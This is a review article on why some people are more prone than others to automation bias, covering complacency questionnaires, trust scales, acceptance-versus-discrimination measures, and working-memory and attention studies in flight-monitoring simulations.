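# Individual differences in susceptibility to automation bias

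## What automation bias is and what it means to be prone to it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking it oneself, and so to adopt the aid's errors. The aid may be a cockpit warning system, a program that screens prescriptions or a chatbot. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the tendency in aviation and later documented it in software that supports clinical decisions. Researchers who study individual differences ask whether some people are more prone to it than others, and whether those people can be identified in advance.

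The errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the aid, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation past a sign that marks the road as closed. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five experiments, makes the same distinction. Under its definition, following wrong advice is a commission error only if the person has other information to check the advice against and either fails to consult it or goes against it.

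In the first of these experiments, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate and that the aid was not.

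*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed with software that raises alerts about possible errors. The software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct. When it was incorrect, errors rose by 86.6%, because participants overlooked errors that it didn't flag and acted on false alerts. Some of the overlooked errors were potentially lethal. Researchers now also use the same two terms for clinicians who consult AI systems, as in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

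Complacency, a closely related idea with a separate research tradition, means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and automation bias where people use imperfect decision aids. They concluded that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both occur in novices and experts. The overlap is clearest in omission errors, such as when a student using a joystick misses a gauge because the aid gave no alert, which fits either description.

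Research on AI advice mostly uses the terms "overreliance" and "underreliance" instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. Overreliance is largely the same as the commission error. In a 1997 survey of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and used "disuse" for something close to underreliance, the neglect of automation that could have helped. Underreliance matters too, because a person who ignores every aid will never show automation bias but will also never get any help.

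### Why researchers expected people to differ

Parasuraman and Riley listed large individual differences as one reason the use of automation is hard to predict. The usual explanations of automation bias suggest where such differences might come from.

Checking an aid takes effort, and people weigh that effort against how much they value a right answer. People high in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, should therefore be more willing to check. So should people high in cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer that is wrong, which psychologists measure with short trick problems. People also differ in how readily they trust machines in general, before using any particular one, which researchers call propensity to trust. Researchers have also built questionnaires for complacency potential, a supposed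 lasting tendency to monitor automation too little. If attention is as central as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, then attentional control, the ability to keep attention on a goal despite distraction, should matter too. Finally, people are unlikely to catch an error unless they know enough to recognise it, either about the task or about how AI systems work and fail (AI literacy).

These are reasonable guesses, but all of them call for caution because, in Parasuraman and Manzey's own model, complacency and bias result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. Someone who checks everything on a quiet morning may check very little while holding a joystick steady and watching several gauges.

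### What a claim of individual difference requires

Calling some people prone to automation bias implies that people differ in how much they show it, that these differences persist across occasions and tasks, and that something measurable beforehand predicts them. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka analysed, one followed none of the six wrong directives and nine followed all six. Luck alone would produce some spread, but probably not this much. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each wrong directive, about three would have followed all six.

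A single session cannot show that such a difference lasts. A student who was tired, or who decided early on that the aid was good enough, would make error after error that day and might be no worse than anyone else a week later. Researchers have to measure the same people again, preferably with another task and another aid, and see whether those who erred most the first time do so the second time. The reliability of a measure is how consistently it ranks the same people on repetition. (The field also uses "reliability" for how often an aid is right, which is a separate matter.)

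Researchers commonly measure how well one score predicts another with the correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely the two scores rise and fall together across people. At 0 there is no such tendency, and at 1 the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The square of the correlation is the variance explained, the share of the differences between people that the predictor accounts for. A correlation of .30 therefore explains 9% of the variance.

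Skitka reported much higher figures. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of .66, or 44% of the variance. But the students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so their answers may describe what they had just done rather than predict it. Students who estimated that the aid had given many inappropriate directives made fewer commission errors (−.44, or 19% of the variance), but this result is uncertain for the same reason. Their suspicion may have protected them, or they may have checked more and therefore caught and counted more of the wrong directives.

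When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a person followed a piece of wrong advice, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A person who follows 60% of wrong advice has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a person who follows 30% has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5, although the first person errs only twice as often. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The measure can also express how strongly an aid sways people's final decisions, as in the "technology dominance" framework that *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes.

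### Acceptance rate and discrimination

Many experiments on automation bias rely on wrong-advice trials, in which the experimenter knows that the aid's advice is incorrect. The obvious score is how often a person follows the wrong advice, but this is an ambiguous measure of proneness, as a worked example shows.

Suppose two reviewers each judge whether 100 payments are fraudulent, using an automated aid that is right on 80 of them. Reviewer A follows 90% of the aid's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Reviewer B follows 60% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Because there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects wrong advice gets the case right.

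| Per 100 cases | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (correct) | 72 | 48 |
| Right advice rejected (error) | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong advice followed (error) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct answers | 80 | 62 |
| Acceptance rate | 84% | 54% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points |

B looks far more resistant to wrong advice, with half as many commission errors as A, but also gets 18 fewer cases right. The two reviewers differ widely in acceptance rate, which is the share of all advice a person follows, right or wrong. They are equal in discrimination, which is how much more often a person follows right advice than wrong advice. A follows 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while B follows 60% and 30%. The difference is 30 percentage points for both, so B makes fewer commission errors because B rejects more advice overall.

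A is not a good reviewer either. A overrides the aid 16 times, eight times rightly and eight times wrongly, and so gets 80 answers correct, the same number as the aid would alone. B overrides it 46 times and is right in 14 of them. Which reviewer does better depends on how accurate the aid is. If it were right half the time, both would score 65%. If it were right in only 30% of cases, B would score 67% and A 55%.

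The better choice also depends on the stakes. At 80% accuracy, B would be better only if following a piece of wrong advice did more than four times the damage of rejecting a piece of right advice, which is possible in some jobs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures mistakes of reliance by how much they lower the expected score, and separates the loss due to accepting too much or too little advice from the other losses in a person's decisions. Distance from the best level of acceptance is a misleading measure when many levels give about the same expected score.

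An acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to the quality of decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7% of cases. The final answers are all correct if the person overrides only wrong advice, but only a third are correct if the person overrides only right advice. Different criteria for "too much" acceptance can also give different results. The criteria in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) include accepting suggestions more often than the system is accurate, and accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Reviewer A, who accepts 84% of suggestions from a system that is 80% accurate, overrelies by the first criterion but is far from doing so by the second.

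In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory to separate the two quantities. They count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. From the two rates, they calculate how well people tell right advice from wrong and how ready they are to accept advice of any quality. On their scale, which converts percentages into distances on a normal curve, A would tell right advice from wrong somewhat better than B (1.03 against 0.78), although the two are equal in percentage points. Their model also implies that people less accurate than the AI gain by accepting more of its advice.

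They applied this to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own judgment, people took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These percentages cover only disagreements, which is partly why they are so much lower than those of the two reviewers. Still, people on average behaved more like B than like A, in that they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds. In such a population, a person who makes few commission errors may well be stubborn rather than discerning.

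A person who gives the same wrong answer as the aid may have arrived at it alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only where a person's initial answer and the advice differ. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice is overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is a failure to use the aid. Where the initial answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. A simpler and older scoring method counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, including those the person would have given anyway. Raees and Papangelis found this method in ten of their 22 experiments.

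Experimenters can get around this in two ways. They can ask for an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of those 22 experiments did, but this makes people work on the problem first, which ordinary use of an aid does not require. They can also compare people who have the aid with people who do not, as Skitka did. This comparison shows how many errors the aid adds across a group, but a claim about individual differences requires knowing which members would have made the same errors without it, and the comparison cannot show that.

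## Questionnaires on complacency, trust and personality

A questionnaire would be the cheapest way to identify people prone to automation bias, if the answers predicted who would stop checking the machine. An airline or a hospital could then screen people before they used an automated system. Psychologists have been writing such questionnaires since the early 1990s, but it has been harder to show that the answers match what the same people do when a system fails while they are using it.

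### The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale

Much of this research goes back to a scale that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) developed in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They distinguished complacent behaviour from the potential for it. In their account, confidence in automation leads to poor monitoring only when combined with something else, such as heavy workload, fatigue, unfamiliar equipment or poor communication within a crew. Their example is a pilot who skips items on a take-off checklist for years without mishap. The habit causes trouble only when one of the skipped items is faulty and the pilot is also busy.

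The scale began as 100 statements about the benefits and drawbacks of automation, drawn from aviation incident reports, older questionnaires about computers, and conversations with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the incident reports then picked 20. Four of these were fillers to check that people were answering carefully, and the other 16 are scored. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80, with higher totals indicating higher complacency potential. The readers picked statements that seemed relevant, without using data on whether people who agreed with them had missed more failures.

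Singh and his co-authors gave the questionnaire to 139 undergraduates with a mean age of about 20. The average total was 57.7, well above the midpoint of 48, and nobody scored below 40. They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose answers rise and fall together. It produced five groups. They labelled one "general automation" and treated the other four as components of complacency:

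- Confidence (four items), such as preferring computer-aided laser surgery to manual surgery for removing a tumour.
- Reliance (three items), such as believing that cash machines protect an account against dishonest people.
- Trust (three items), such as preferring to order goods by computer than from a sales representative on the phone.
- Safety (two items), such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller."

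Some of the items refer to outdated technology. One asks whether card catalogues are more reliable than computer searches for finding things in a library, and another whether the respondent would use the timer on a video recorder to tape an important programme. People who have never used a card catalogue or a video recorder have to guess, which adds noise to the total score. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley rewrote the items around technology in common use and added questions about how often respondents used it.

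Updating the devices does not solve the more basic problem that most items measure respondents' opinions of how well machines work. A person who agrees that CT scans give very reliable diagnoses may be well informed rather than complacent. None of the 12 statements printed under the four complacency headings covers how often the respondent would check a machine that is already running.

The published evidence that the scale measures one thing consistently is also weaker than it appears. Psychologists often measure the agreement among a questionnaire's items with a coefficient called alpha, which approaches 1 when people who endorse one item tend to endorse the rest. Singh and colleagues reported an alpha of .90 for the whole scale and between .82 and .95 for the four complacency factors. But their largest factor accounted for only 19.1% of the variance in the answers, which corresponds to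 an eigenvalue (the factor's size, counted in items) of 3.05. For *k* items with equal spread, alpha cannot exceed *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − 1/eigenvalue). With 16 items, this gives a ceiling of about .72, which is below the reported .90.

Later data are closer to the lower figure. In work published in 2019 by the developers of a replacement scale, 475 people answered the 12 printed items online. Alpha was .74 overall and .71 for the confidence items, but only .39 for reliance, .38 for trust and .34 for safety. Neither the original four factors nor a single general factor fitted the answers well. Such low internal consistency also weakens any correlation the scale might have with behaviour.

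The scores seem stable over time. Three months after the first session, 44 of the 139 students returned a second copy by post, and their two totals correlated at .87. This is good evidence that attitudes towards automation persist, at least among those who replied, but not that monitoring behaviour does.

### Scores compared with monitoring

The behavioural tests of the scale use a simulated flight task much like Skitka's. Participants keep a marker on target and balance fuel between tanks by hand, while an automated system monitors gauges and corrects any fault. Occasionally the system fails to correct a fault, and the participant is supposed to notice. Missing such a failure is an omission error, and researchers usually measure complacency by the proportion of these failures that a participant catches.

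The earliest of these tests, *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993), had 24 participants, none of them pilots. Among participants with high complacency-potential scores, those with higher scores tended to detect a smaller proportion of automation failures (r = −.42). Singh called this relationship, which accounts for 18% of the variance, modest. The estimate is also very imprecise. If half of the participants counted as high scorers, it comes from 12 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about −.80 to +.20.

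*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes a 2001 experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues at NASA added two questionnaires. One measured boredom proneness with 28 yes-or-no statements, such as "It is easy for me to concentrate on my activities". The other measured cognitive failure, or everyday absent-mindedness, by asking how often in the past six months respondents had done things such as failing to notice signposts. Forty undergraduates took part in two 40-minute sessions on consecutive days. Those who scored above the median for complacency did worse at monitoring the automation.

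The higher half also did worse at the tracking task, which complacency does not easily explain. If these students had neglected the gauges in favour of the manual tasks, they should have tracked at least as well as the others. They may simply have been less skilled or less motivated.

The correlations among the three questionnaires raise the same doubt. Complacency potential correlated at .60 with boredom proneness and at .71 with cognitive failure, and boredom proneness correlated at .72 with cognitive failure. It isn't obvious why opinions about things like cash machines should share half their variance with lapses like overlooking signposts. Scores that overlap this much cannot show that attitudes to automation in particular caused the missed failures. Prinzel and colleagues concluded that personality differences affect who becomes complacent, but Gawron gives no separate monitoring result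 for boredom proneness or cognitive failure. She also doesn't report whether the same students missed failures on both days, which would have been direct evidence of a lasting tendency.

*An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001), a master's thesis from the same year, examined the same three traits and reached the same conclusion. It is probably not independent support. DeVries co-authored the NASA report, and two of the report's other authors sat on the thesis committee, so the two documents very likely describe the same students.

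In two further experiments, described in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested ways of switching the tracking task between manual and automatic control. They analysed data from 36 students in each experiment, again divided at the median complacency score. In both experiments, they reported no effect of the score on how many automation failures people caught.

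Students with high and low complacency scores did differ in situation awareness in the first experiment. After each trial the screen went blank and participants had to recall the readings on five of the surrounding displays. High scorers got 54.5% right and low scorers 73.3%. The gap was largest among students whose tracking task changed modes on a schedule unrelated to their own brain activity. In the second experiment, the complacency score had no significant effect on recall.

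Each experiment had only about 18 people in each half of its sample and could easily have missed a small or moderate effect, so the absence of a result does not refute the 1993 finding. Splitting people at the median made a miss more likely, because it treats someone one point above the median the same as the highest scorer. The second experiment was still large enough to detect an effect of how often the automation failed. Students caught 90.9% of the failures when the automation failed 35% of the time and 79.6% when it failed 10% of the time.

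### The 2019 revision

The Automation-Induced Complacency Potential–Revised scale (AICP-R), published in 2019 as a replacement for the earlier scale, is based on Parasuraman and Manzey's view of complacency as a problem of attention. Its ten items are therefore about using and monitoring automation, and none mentions a particular device. Many describe a person who is busy, because the developers reasoned that almost everyone would claim to monitor carefully if they had nothing else to do.

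The 475 respondents were online workers, not pilots or control-room staff. The developers randomly split them into two halves, looked for groups of items in one half and confirmed the grouping in the other. The items formed two groups that were only weakly correlated (.14), and the developers advised treating them as separate scales. Alleviating Workload covers attitudes to using automation when busy, with items such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload". Monitoring covers attitudes to watching automation as it works, with items such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time".

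Only Monitoring predicted the measure of complacency. People who thought that watching automation was a waste of time said they would watch it less, with a correlation of −.38, or 14% of the variance. The −0.42 often cited for this result is a regression coefficient, the change in one score per point of another with other scores held constant, so squaring it does not give the variance explained. It is also unrelated to the −.42 that Singh found in 1993 using the older scale and failures that people actually missed.

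For the outcome measure, respondents imagined that they were very busy and rated, from "never" to "constantly", how often they would monitor an automated system in five hypothetical situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. They rated this intention minutes after rating their attitude to monitoring, on the same form and in much the same words. Some correlation was therefore almost certain, and 14% is not a large share for two sets of questions so alike. The ratings also don't show how people would monitor a real system while busy with another task. The developers recognised this and recommended eye tracking, or timing how quickly people notice an aid's failures, as the proper test.

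*MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for measuring human factors in cybersecurity, lists both the 1993 scale, as a measure of predisposition to complacency, and the AICP-R. An organisation's choice between them matters more than the names suggest. In the 2019 sample, the older scale correlated at .54 with the AICP-R's Alleviating Workload subscale but at only .05 with Monitoring, the only subscale that predicted anything. The older scale and Monitoring would therefore often pick out different people.

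Some newer questionnaires ask instead about behaviour in a task the respondent has been working on. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews one that asks people how they relied on generative AI while solving problems and sorts their answers into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. The questionnaire's developers confirmed these four categories in a second activity with 1,173 responses. Respondents do not have to imagine a situation, but those who accept output without noticing its errors may not know they were thoughtless.

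### General trust and the perfect-automation schema

Propensity to trust is a broader idea than complacency potential. The Propensity to Trust Machines questionnaire has six items, including "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" and the reverse-scored "For the most part, I distrust machines". Experimenters still use similar items. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about listings from the German market, averages responses to five statements of trust and one of distrust.

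People who readily trust machines should accept their advice more often, but this trust gives no reason to expect better or worse discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. Someone with a high propensity to trust may simply resemble Reviewer A in the payment-fraud example. A propensity score could identify poor judgment, rather than just willingness to accept advice, only if it predicted discrimination.

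The perfect-automation schema is the more specific belief that automation performs without fault. Its questionnaire measures high expectations, with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions", and all-or-none thinking, with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken". In theory, people who hold the schema lose more trust than others after seeing an error, but in earlier research only all-or-none thinking predicted such losses. Someone with this outlook might therefore overrely on an aid until its first visible mistake and underrely on it afterward. How many commission errors they made would depend largely on when that mistake came.

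The measurement is again shaky. In the 2019 sample the two parts had alphas of .69 and .64, and the estimated correlation between them was .60, whereas earlier samples had given .05 and .38. The same 475 people answered all of these questionnaires, so their results allow a direct comparison:

| Scale | Correlation with propensity to trust | Correlation with stated monitoring | Variance in stated monitoring explained |
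|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (1993) | .54 | −.08 | under 1% |
| AICP-R, Alleviating Workload | .56 | −.07 | under 1% |
| AICP-R, Monitoring | .16 | −.38 | 14% |
| Perfect automation, high expectations | .35 | −.25 | 6% |
| Perfect automation, all-or-none thinking | −.04 | −.09 | under 1% |
| Propensity to trust | – | −.15 | 2% |

Judging by the first column of figures, much of what the 1993 scale measures is general trust in machines. This trust was only weakly related to how often people expected to check on a machine. People can trust an autopilot and still intend to monitor it, or they may distrust it but be too busy to do so.

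People with high expectations of automation can still respond to evidence about its accuracy. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) reports a simulated baggage-screening task in which 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, helped by an automated aid whose accuracy varied. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more, both upwards and downwards, when the aid's accuracy changed. This suggests that their trust was better calibrated than that of participants with lower expectations.

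The difference also disappeared when the experimenters changed what participants believed was causing the aid's errors. People who blame an error on something outside the aid, such as a difficult image, can learn when to expect the next one, while people who decide that the aid is simply bad have nothing further to learn. If changing the explanation is enough to remove the advantage, then the advantage depends on how people interpret errors and is not a fixed property of the person. The outcome was rated trust, though, and a screener whose ratings closely follow the aid's accuracy may still clear a bag that contains a weapon.

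### Trust in one particular system

Unlike a general propensity to trust, trust in a particular system builds on experience with it, so scores on a questionnaire about it should change when the system does. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a 12-item scale of this kind and a three-item short form, whose scores changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. The short form also predicted people's intention to rely on the system. According to the review, a high or low trust score alone cannot show that someone has good judgment, because appropriate reliance requires trust to change with evidence about performance.

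Trust in a specific system usually influences a decision more directly than general trust in AI does. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI-mediated financial advice, general trust in AI had a small association with how far people intended to rely on the advice (standardised coefficient .227). The coefficient fell to .053 once the analysis included people's evaluations of the advice itself. General trust therefore influenced intentions mostly through those evaluations. The study measured only intentions and did not require anyone to follow the advice.

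*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a link with actual choices. The study recruited 208 people online to assess eight claims each, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and stated its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open two evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 38 percentage points.

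Participants who reported more trust in the system used its verdicts more often, with a correlation of .425 (18% of the variance). This is larger than most of the figures for general propensity, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after all eight decisions, so their answers may reflect how the decisions had gone, as with Skitka's questionnaire. Some of their comments suggest this. One participant, for example, found the AI less trustworthy whenever its decision contradicted the evidence. The questionnaire also covered intentions as well as beliefs, and asking people whether they would rely on a system is nearly the same as measuring whether they have just relied on it.

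Moreover, the outcome was the acceptance rate, so the correlation cannot show whether trusting participants were worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The results on checking are a little more informative. People with more trust said they had used the evidence documents in fewer of their decisions (a correlation of −.29, explaining 8% of the variance) and the AI's explanations in more (.26, explaining 7%). These results are consistent with trust replacing checking, but also with checking lowering trust.

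The .425 correlation is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups that saw different explanations, and the correlation between trust and use of the verdicts was negative in every group (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Groups with negative correlations can produce a positive one when combined, but only if they differ greatly from one another in both trust and use. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in either, and they offered no explanation alongside the figures. The most likely cause is a scoring reversal in one of the analyses. Even with the signs reversed, the three correlations average about .29, which would explain 8% of the variance rather than 18%. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 18% is better treated as a possible upper figure than as an established one. Sun's (2026) doctoral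 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study and does not count as a replication.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, reports a smaller figure for trust in a specific system. Participants chose between approval and rejection before and after an exchange with the AI, and 38–44% of them switched from approval to rejection. Of the several dimensions of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, and its standardised coefficient of .209 was barely significant (*p* = .040). The participant's earlier decision was a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of .479.

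Experiments that plant wrong answers in a chatbot's output come closer to measuring automation bias, because they can test whether people who trust AI more are more likely to accept those answers.

### The Big Five and other personality traits

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits might affect automation bias, but their effects are hard to guess. A conscientious person might check more, and an agreeable one might go along with a machine as readily as with a colleague. An anxious person could as plausibly check everything as rely on the aid for reassurance.

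Extraversion has been part of this research from the start. Alongside the complacency scale, Singh gave the 24 non-pilots the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older questionnaire that places people between introversion and extraversion. Their extraversion scores were unrelated to how well they monitored the automation. Participants also rated their energetic arousal, or how lively they felt, on a checklist of adjectives. Those who scored high caught more failures when the automation's accuracy stayed constant, but only early in the task. The checklist may also reflect how someone felt that day more than a stable trait.

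A doctoral thesis, *Can I get a second opinion?*, included a full Big Five inventory in a study of automated advice for medical screening decisions. Participants also answered questionnaires on propensity to trust, complacency potential, trust in other people, risk-taking, desire for control, self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability to cope) and the use of technology. Their characteristics predicted how much they trusted the automation but did not significantly predict their use of it.

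That split between attitude and behaviour matters for any claim about personality. When a trait predicts how warmly people speak of automation, both measurements come from self-descriptions, and people who describe themselves favourably may describe machines favourably too. Use of an aid is a better outcome to measure because it involves a decision, but it is not the same as automation bias. The thesis therefore provides no evidence that any Big Five trait predicts behaviour, and it did not test whether any of them predicts following wrong advice.

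Using many questionnaires also makes it easy to find isolated significant results by chance. The Big Five supply five scores, and other scales can easily bring the total to fifteen. If fifteen independent scores were all unrelated to behaviour, at least one would still be significant at the usual 5% level in 54% of studies (1 − 0.95¹⁵). A trait should therefore be given much weight only if it also predicts behaviour in a second sample, preferably with a different aid. Extraversion failed to predict behaviour at the first attempt, in Singh's simulation, and in the thesis on medical screening there was no significant predictor of behaviour.

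## Monitoring simulations: working memory and attention

If complacency is mainly a problem of attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, tests of attention and memory should be better than people's opinions of machines at identifying who misses automation failures. These tests also measure performance, so they don't depend on people describing themselves accurately. Researchers have mostly tried them in simulations that give one person too much to watch.

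### How the simulations work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) served as a model for later studies. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on the same kind of flight simulation used to test the complacency questionnaire. They managed tracking and fuel by hand while an automated routine detected malfunctions but missed some. The routine's accuracy stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

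After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant accuracy were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine kept changing in accuracy. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether accuracy was constant or changing. The manual work is therefore essential to the design, because people show little complacency without it.

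Besides the share of failures each person detects, researchers may score how long each detection takes. They usually score the manual tasks as well, since a person could catch every failure by neglecting those tasks.

This design tests complacency more than the acceptance of advice because the automation makes no recommendations. It works in the background, and its failures may produce no message to accept or reject. The typical mistake is an omission error by someone who was looking elsewhere. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were correct 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because a false alarm draws attention. Someone who divides attention well among displays might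 still judge advice poorly when it is plainly in view.

### Testing working memory and attentional control

Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, and working memory capacity is how much it can hold. Psychologists measure capacity with complex span tasks, which combine remembering with some other mental work. *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) used one called operation span. Participants solve a simple arithmetic problem, see a letter, solve another problem, see another letter, and finally recall the letters in order. They score one point per letter for each set they recall perfectly and nothing for other sets, up to a maximum of 75. They must also get most of the arithmetic right, so that they can't ignore it and rehearse the letters.

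A common test of attentional control is the antisaccade task, which Burgoyne and Engle (2020) describe. An asterisk flickers on a screen, and the participant has to look in the opposite direction. Participants have almost nothing to remember, but resisting the urge to look at the asterisk is hard. Many studies of automation instead use a questionnaire in which people rate how well they focus and shift their attention, though people may not judge their own attention accurately.

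Working memory and attentional control overlap, and researchers disagree about which one matters. Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023), in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, point out that working memory tests measure both storage and controlled attention, so a correlation between operation span and monitoring could come from either. Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022), in *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, argue that attentional control is the better predictor of behaviour, and Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, treat it as the mechanism underlying cognitive abilities in general. Engle co-wrote all three papers, as well as *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*, in which Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023) acknowledge a heated debate over what attentional control is.

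### How well the tests predict performance

The broadest summary is a US Air Force report, *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), which pooled correlations from earlier studies. Performance on tasks done with automation correlated at .43 with working memory (18% of the variance), .33 with self-rated attentional control (11%), and .52 with spatial ability, such as mentally rotating a cube (27%). These correlations are larger than most of those for trust or personality.

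But performance here means whatever each experiment scored, including the speed and accuracy of tasks unrelated to catching the automation's mistakes. Brady and colleagues also wanted to estimate how individual differences relate to complacency, but they found too few comparable studies. Their results show that more able people do better in these simulations, not whether they are less complacent.

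Leidheiser cites an experiment by de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2010) in which people with greater working memory capacity performed better at an automated unmanned-aircraft task. In another experiment, by Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin, high capacity reduced the harm done by faulty automation that took over more of the task. The second result is more relevant to complacency because it concerns what happens when the automation is wrong.

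Leidheiser's own experiment separated performance from complacency. Forty students and 42 older adults had to pair enemy units on a map with the closest friendly unit while watching a panel for a particular call sign. An aid listed the distances, which were wrong on 20% of trials. One version of the aid listed all nine pairings and the other only the best three. The aid's output was closer to advice than in the 1993 design, but participants still had to divide their attention between tasks.

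Among the older adults, working memory capacity explained 18.2% of the variance in accuracy with the longer list and 11.3% with the shorter one. Among the students, it did not predict accuracy with either list. Leidheiser then scored each person's complacency with the shorter list by how much their accuracy and speed differed between trials with right and wrong distances. After accounting for age, working memory explained only another 1.3% of the variance in this score, which was not significant. Contrary to expectation, higher capacity went with slightly more complacency.

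When the shorter list was wrong, participants' accuracy varied widely, averaging 44% with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of more than 30 percentage points. Each person had about 16 such trials, so if everyone had been equally likely to answer correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 12 points. Some of the remaining spread must reflect skill at reading the map, but operation span was a poor predictor of who depended on the aid.

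Attentional control may be a better predictor. In *A New Look at the Relationship Between Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, Textor, Pak and colleagues (2026) gave participants ability tests and then a targeting task, which they did by hand or with one of two kinds of aid. Attentional control predicted performance at every level of automation. Decision recommendations from an aid compensated for limited working memory, but only when they were correct. The study again measured task performance, not how often people checked the aid.

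Researchers can also measure how long people take to respond to a failure. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Jipp had 85 people monitor automated aircraft functions, where one failure sometimes followed another. People reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first, an effect known as cognitive lock-up. EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory* explains it as a tendency to stay focused on the initial problem while others develop. Participants with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both failures, with a small advantage on the first and a larger one on the second. These abilities may therefore help people recover from a failure more than they help them notice it.

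### Vigilance among operators of simulated unmanned aircraft

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. Operators of unmanned aircraft need it because their missions are often long and monotonous. Brady and colleagues found that working memory (.31) and self-rated attentional control (.28) both correlated with performance on monitoring tasks, including standard vigilance tests. People who said they handled stress by concentrating on the task did better (.34), and those who said they tried to avoid the source of stress did worse (−.33).

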